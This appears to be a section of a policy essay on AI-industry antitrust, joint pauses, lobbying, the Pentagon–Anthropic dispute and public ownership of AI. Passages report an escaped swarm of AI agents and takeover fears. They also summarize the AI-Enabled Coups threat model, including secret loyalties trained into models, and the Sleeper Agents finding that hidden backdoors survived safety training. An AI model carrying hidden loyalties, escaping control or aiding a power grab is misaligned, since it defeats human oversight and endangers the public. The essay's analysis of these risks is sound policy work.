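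The evaluators would know much more than Roosevelt's officials knew about steel, but knowledge alone would not make them effective monitors. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) to Amodei's comparison of such monitors with bank regulators. Banks take their regulators seriously because the government can impose heavy penalties, and evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power. The bank-style examiners that Herbert Croly wanted in 1909 would have had statutory authority. Amodei's proposed legislation would answer part of Karpf's objection if Congress passed it.

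### Do these rules keep rivals out?

Critics think the proposals would protect Anthropic from competition. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses and are notorious for delays. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true but doesn't fully answer the accusation, because an industry can thrive while its rules make it very hard for new firms to enter, as the market for large airliners suggests.

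The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for its generic competitors and makes it too expensive for them to pass. The article's main example is open-weight models. Amodei has told the Senate that open-source AI is on a dangerous path, and a government that could block models would probably block some open-weight ones.

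The effect on competition could be large, because the leading developers could charge more if testing kept open-weight models off the market. The safety concern is also real, because developers cannot recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards. A rule against dangerous open-weight models would therefore, whatever its intent, both reduce a risk to the public and increase the leading developers' market power.

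The cost of testing could also keep out small developers. If an approval cost $20 million, it would add 2 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would be about four times the cost that DeepSeek reported for its V3 training run. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring tests only for models above a certain level of ability, or by paying for the tests. Neither step would help a small developer whose model was as capable as the leaders', and its model might be just as dangerous.

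A national law can also benefit companies by replacing state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. The bill would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Kolko thought railroad executives preferred federal regulation to state rules for a similar reason.

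None of this shows that Anthropic's concern is insincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to assume that Amodei means what he writes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. A leader gives up less than its rivals do if everyone agrees to hold their positions.

### The dispute of September 2026

Pressure for a joint slowdown had been growing since the summer. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers create AI systems above a given level of ability.

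On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. He feared that a swarm of AI agents like the one that had escaped from OpenAI could take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He wanted the leading developers to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Because such an agreement might break antitrust law, he suggested that the government mediate the talks, or at least grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

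Amodei's rivals responded the same day, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI sells data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote that "Dario is right." Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, but said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called Amodei's proposal a plan to "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic."

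Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, discussed the idea three days later at Georgetown University. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said he was very suspicious of companies that asked for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he thought the regulations would be "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge." Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* adds that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

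Ferguson makes a good point about combining an antitrust exemption with safety regulations. An exemption alone would let the leading developers slow down together, but newcomers could then overtake them. Regulations might keep newcomers out, but without an exemption the leaders would still compete with each other. A company that got both could move slowly without much fear of losing customers.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on September 17 that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption earlier that year in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress nearly always passes. This effort came before Amodei's essay, so the idea was not just a reaction to one week of alarming news. But a defense bill is a poor place to debate an exemption, since few members would vote against the whole bill over one clause.

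On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California and asked to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement, largely through public statements on September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption.

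The weakest part of the subscribers' case is probably the evidence of an agreement. Altman and Musk said they agreed with an opinion, and nobody announced a schedule or a limit on training. Their commitments to admit outside evaluators did not reduce what anyone sells. The subscribers would have a much better case if they found private messages in which the companies agreed on how much to slow down.

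Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, the anti-monopoly group that Barry Lynn directs, want safety talks without an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), they call the companies' request a ruse and propose supervised talks until Washington has better leadership. Supervision has a clear advantage over a waiver, because an official in the room can keep a conversation about safety tests from turning to prices or release dates. It would work only if the official understood the subject and the government wanted to supervise. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September, but Amodei wrote in November that a White House accord had since recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

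### What the law allows without an exemption

Antitrust law does not forbid competitors to cooperate on safety. Courts judge most agreements between competitors case by case, under the rule of reason. A few kinds of agreement, chiefly those that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are usually illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification.

Much safety work therefore carries fairly little antitrust risk. Developers can test each other's models, share accident reports and write common technical standards, as long as they do not exchange commercial secrets. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information in March 2025. A good motive would not excuse an agreement on prices. Felstead gives the example of two developers that promise not to sell their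 safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford safety research. A court could well find that promise illegal per se.

A joint pause is the hardest case, because stopping development restricts output. Felstead analyzes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on what makes the developers stop.

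| Version of the pause | Why a developer stops | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | It decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract between developers | It has promised its competitors | High, because the contract limits output directly |
| Shared auditor | It has promised an auditor who tests every developer's models | Somewhat lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
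| Law or regulation | The government requires it | None, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that developers would trust a pause only if it included firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. A purely voluntary pause is legal but gives developers no assurance that the others will stick to it.

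The developers could argue that a pause protects the public, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defense. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, and claimed that low-priced engineering would endanger public safety. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the country, so a court is unlikely to accept that competition itself is the danger. In the subscribers' lawsuit, the law recognizes the subscribers' loss from slower progress but has no obvious way to account for externalities such as the safety of people who have never subscribed.

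The engineers' case is not an exact match for an AI pause, because their rule limited bidding on ordinary projects, while a pause would follow a failed test for a specific danger. The Supreme Court has also declined to apply the per se rule where judges had little experience with an arrangement, or where an industry could not offer its product without some cooperation. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause that an independent auditor triggered, but a company's lawyers could hardly promise that. A losing defendant owes three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials have chosen not to.

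That weakens the case for the waiver Amodei requested. A waiver from only the FTC or the Justice Department would be a promise that those agencies would not sue, and it would not bind the states or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. Only Congress could give the developers full protection.

Smaller steps might still help. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024 and have since asked for public comment on replacing them. New guidelines could specify which kinds of safety work the agencies consider lawful. An article in Lawfare proposes that Congress create safe harbors for safety work, modeled on the existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. That exemption is a better model for reporting accidents than for pausing, because companies that warn each other about an attack keep selling their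 products.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds, but also considers it the least likely one in the near term. The statute would avoid the antitrust problem because developers would not need to agree with each other. It would also let officials who answer to the public decide how much progress to give up for safety, though they would still need the developers' data to set the thresholds.

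### What U.S. Steel's experience suggests

AI developers want a firmer assurance than the informal consent Roosevelt gave U.S. Steel in 1907. The public has good reason to want more than Roosevelt got, since he relied on the company's word and set no conditions. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could supply independent facts, provided they answered to the government and the companies could not remove them.

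Emergency cooperation can also outlast the emergency, as Gary's dinners did. An exemption for a pause would need an end date, or at least a test for when the exemption ends. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

Approval from rivals is poor evidence that an agreement serves the public. U.S. Steel's competitors praised the company in court, partly because its high prices protected them. Altman and Musk might also benefit if Anthropic, which was ahead in September, slowed down. Their support shows that a deal is possible, but it is little evidence that the deal would make anyone safer.

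The comparison fails in an important way, however, because steady steel prices mainly helped steelmakers at buyers' expense, whereas a slower AI race could protect people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The hacking of Hugging Face and Modal Labs shows that the danger to them is real. The public might reasonably accept a cost to subscribers for that protection, but it had no comparable reason to accept a cost to steel buyers.

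Cheating would be easier to hide in AI, too. A steelmaker that cut its prices had to tell its customers, so its rivals soon heard about it, but a developer can train a model in private for months. The steelmakers could cooperate for several years through dinners, without penalties, but a pause in AI development would probably collapse without inspections. The need for inspections gives the developers a better argument for an exemption than Gary had. However, the inspectors would see each company's plans, which could make ordinary collusion easier if that information reached its rivals.

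U.S. Steel gained less from cooperation because smaller steelmakers took its customers. A pause among a few American developers would have the same weakness, because Chinese and open-weight developers could use the time to catch up. To address this, Amodei proposes seeking an understanding with China, keeping restrictions on selling it advanced chips, and letting the government block models that fail safety tests. If those measures worked, they would make a pause more effective, but they would also give the participating developers protection from outside competition that Gary never had.

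## Power over governments, and governments' power over AI firms

Brandeis thought a company could sell cheaply and still be too powerful for a free country, so falling AI prices do not address his objection. Wilson feared that big companies would capture the government. The debate of 1912 mostly neglected the opposite danger, that a government with authority over a few suppliers can use them for its own ends.

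### Lobbying and election money

Washington lobbyists earned a record of almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The largest technology companies have the largest lobbying budgets. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that, across all issues including AI, Amazon spent $17.9 million that year, Google's parent company Alphabet $13.1 million, and Microsoft $9.4 million.

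The frontier developers spend less on lobbying but are catching up. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million, passing Nvidia, and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working early in the year for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, more than one for every two members of Congress.

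In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a thousandth of its estimated cash flow on lobbying. If a court split such a developer in two, each half could still easily afford to lobby and might hire its own lobbyists.

Far more money went into the 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, got $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and large gifts from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried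 to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

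Election results probably understate what political money buys. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money in safe seats, where it could not change the winner but might earn goodwill. By July, the researcher Molly White's site Citation Needed had counted more than $207 million in contributions from AI industry sources to federal recipients, including $42 million to President Trump. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration, according to the Brennan Center.

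The two camps did at least oppose each other. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes White as saying the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." A single dominant developer might have faced no opponent with a similar budget, which is a reason to want several developers even if one could serve everyone more cheaply. But rivals do not check each other where their interests agree, and both camps have supported national rules that would override state laws.

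Antitrust remedies would do little to limit this spending. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave as individuals, and they would be just as rich if OpenAI were split into two companies. Congress also has less power to restrict political spending than it had in 1907, when it banned corporate contributions, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that corporations may spend freely on elections if they act independently of candidates.

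### What agencies depend on

Officials depend on AI companies for knowledge as well as technology. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told *Debatable* that governments often do not know which questions to ask about AI (Chalfant, 2026). Jeff Hauser, who runs a group that monitors corporate influence, replied that officials should collect information from the companies without letting them write the rules. Hauser's distinction is sensible, but officials need their own expertise to judge the information, and Chilukuri expects building it to take time.

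Dependence on the technology is easier to observe, because the government suddenly gave up one of its main suppliers in 2026. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in August 2025 the federal purchasing agency agreed to offer a government version to all three branches. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once and that the Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which used it in national security work, gave itself six months to stop.

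Most agencies could leave Anthropic so quickly because they had other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. The government was more dependent on a company that had something the others lacked. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and by April 17 senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a security risk. According to news reports at the time, the National Security Agency and NASA were already using the model.

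### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government was only a customer of Anthropic in this dispute. It owned no part of the company and had no license to revoke, so its conduct suggests what a supervisor or an owner with more leverage might attempt.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and against mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of military contracts, or make it provide Claude without limits under the Defense Production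 Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense.

Anthropic refused. Along with his order to the agencies, Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help them make the change. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defense. Amazon and Google, which supply most of Anthropic's compute, also sell cloud services to the military, so Hegseth's order, taken literally, could have cut the company off from its data centers. A government can put pressure on a whole industry through a few cloud providers, and this danger of concentration is separate from the prices those providers charge.

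Hegseth also had a serious argument that elected officials and their commanders should decide how the country fights. A supplier with a veto over military operations would hold the kind of private power Brandeis feared. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But the government could have bought elsewhere, as any customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can, and it went much further.

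The courts have split over whether the government's actions against Anthropic were lawful. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. Her ruling blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The day after the formal designation, a Pentagon official had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here."

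On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law that defines risk more broadly. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority worried overly constrained models might shut down during an operation. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept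 the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive.

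If the majority's reading survives, it could apply well beyond Anthropic, because the majority relied partly on Anthropic's ability to shape what each new version of its models will refuse to do, and every developer has that ability. The dispute should also worry supporters of the testing regime that Amodei proposed in June, three months after the blacklisting. Officials who can block an unsafe model can also threaten to block the model of a company that has annoyed them. Congress could limit this danger by writing the grounds for blocking a model into the law and giving companies a quick appeal to a court.

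Competition among AI companies made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A breakup would add suppliers and make each one easier to replace. Each company would therefore have less power to dictate to the government, but also less power to refuse an improper order.

### Could a small group seize power?

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the extreme case, in which someone uses AI to seize a country. Today a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, who can stop it by refusing. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that protection.

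The paper describes three routes to seizing power with AI. A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. Someone inside a developer might train a secret loyalty into its models, and those models could pass it on when they help build later ones. Or a few people might have sole access to a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

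The first route is still some way off. Armies cannot yet do without soldiers, and Anthropic itself objected that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Secret loyalties look more feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a hidden behavior into language models and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. Exclusive access already happens on a small scale, as with Mythos Preview, though competitors have usually caught up within months. The argument becomes much stronger if one developer's lead starts to grow.

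Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want militaries to buy AI from several companies, and they advise against merging frontier development into one national project unless other dangers require it. They also want developers to forbid help with coups, both in the rules they give their models and in their contracts with governments. Anthropic's two restrictions were similar contract terms, though much narrower than a ban on coups, and the company still lost its military business over them.

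### Debs and public ownership

In his speech accepting the Socialist nomination in 1912, Eugene Debs proposed to judge every party by its position on private ownership of the means of life, and he found the Republicans, Democrats and Progressives essentially alike in supporting it. The Socialists agreed with Roosevelt that large-scale industry had come to stay and with Brandeis that its private owners would dominate politics, so they concluded that the public should own it. Their platform called for collective ownership of railroads, telephones and all large-scale industry.

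Public ownership answers Wilson's fear of capture, because no private owner remains to capture the government. But it depends on the government acting for the public, which Debs had personal reasons to doubt. A federal court jailed him in 1895 for defying an order against a railroad strike, and another sentenced him to ten years in 1918 for a speech against the war. That same year the government took over the telephone system and put the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, in charge of it while he was using his control of the mail against socialist newspapers. City-owned electric companies have caused much less alarm, probably because a city controls only its own wires and has no army.

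The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should take over the two companies if investors give up on them. They argue that the companies may never earn a good return, because models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are nearly as good, but that their products would still be useful if investors left.

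Schneier and Sanders would then divide each company in two. Its researchers and product developers would work in something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. Running the models would become a utility, owned locally or regionally, with strict rules on fees. Executives and investors would get no bailout, and staff would earn civil service salaries. They expect this to produce models that are open to inspection and free of advertising, and to end the duplicate training runs of rival companies. Public owners could also slow down for safety without worrying about losing customers.

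Anthropic's public offering in November showed that investors have not given up on it. The plan also has a practical problem, because the companies rent most of their hardware and the government would have no utility to take over. It would have to buy data centers, which might be cheap after a crash, or keep renting from the cloud providers. Many researchers would leave for private employers unless the crash had lowered private salaries too.

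Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that they would not trust the current administration, or in one case any government, with such power. The Pentagon dispute supports their objection. Anthropic could sue because a private company has rights to free speech and due process against the government. A federal laboratory director who refused the same demand could be dismissed, and the laboratory could not sue on its own behalf. National laboratories are also an awkward model for keeping research away from the military, since three American ones exist mainly to design and maintain nuclear weapons.

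### A public service beside private ones

A government could instead run its own AI service alongside private companies. Schneier and Sanders report that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI laboratories, and that those three countries, along with Germany and Australia, have national computing centers where the public can run models.

The American precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electric company founded in 1933. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted it to be a yardstick for judging what private utilities charged. A public AI service would supply the comparison that Brandeis said a price commission would lack, and it would give officials some of the expertise Chilukuri thinks they need.

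A government-run AI service could cost less than a frontier developer, because it could use open-weight models and spend its money on the compute to run them instead of on training. It would still buy chips from Nvidia or its few competitors, and agencies that needed the newest abilities would still have to go to a private company. A president could interfere with it as with any other agency, but users who distrusted it could go elsewhere, which they could not do if the government owned every AI provider.

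### Who would gain power from each remedy

The remedies differ in whether they spread power among more people or hand it to someone else.

| Remedy | Companies' power over government | Government's power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a developer | Falls somewhat, but the owners keep their fortunes | Rises, because each company is easier to replace |
| Separating cloud from models | Falls somewhat | Changes little, because developers still depend on a few clouds |
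| Rules that make switching easier | Falls, because agencies can leave too | Rises a little |
| Power to block unsafe models | Falls, unless the companies capture the testers | Rises a great deal |
| Nationalization | Ends for those companies | Becomes nearly complete |
| Public service beside private ones | Falls | Rises a little |

Nationalization would mostly move power from AI firms to the government, where the same officials would own the technology, decide who could use it and command the army. Letting officials block models would also give them more power, though judges could limit it. A public AI service and rules that help customers switch providers would spread power more widely, because they would give customers and agencies alternatives without letting anyone give orders to a developer. But these measures are too weak to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

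Breakups spread private power but do little to restrain the state. Five small developers that all need military contracts may be no more willing to refuse an improper demand than one large one. The public therefore needs limits on government that hold even if no supplier refuses. Congress could settle the two questions in the Anthropic dispute by deciding when the military may use autonomous weapons and what surveillance of Americans is legal. An official who wanted more authority could not get it by changing suppliers and would have to persuade legislators in public.
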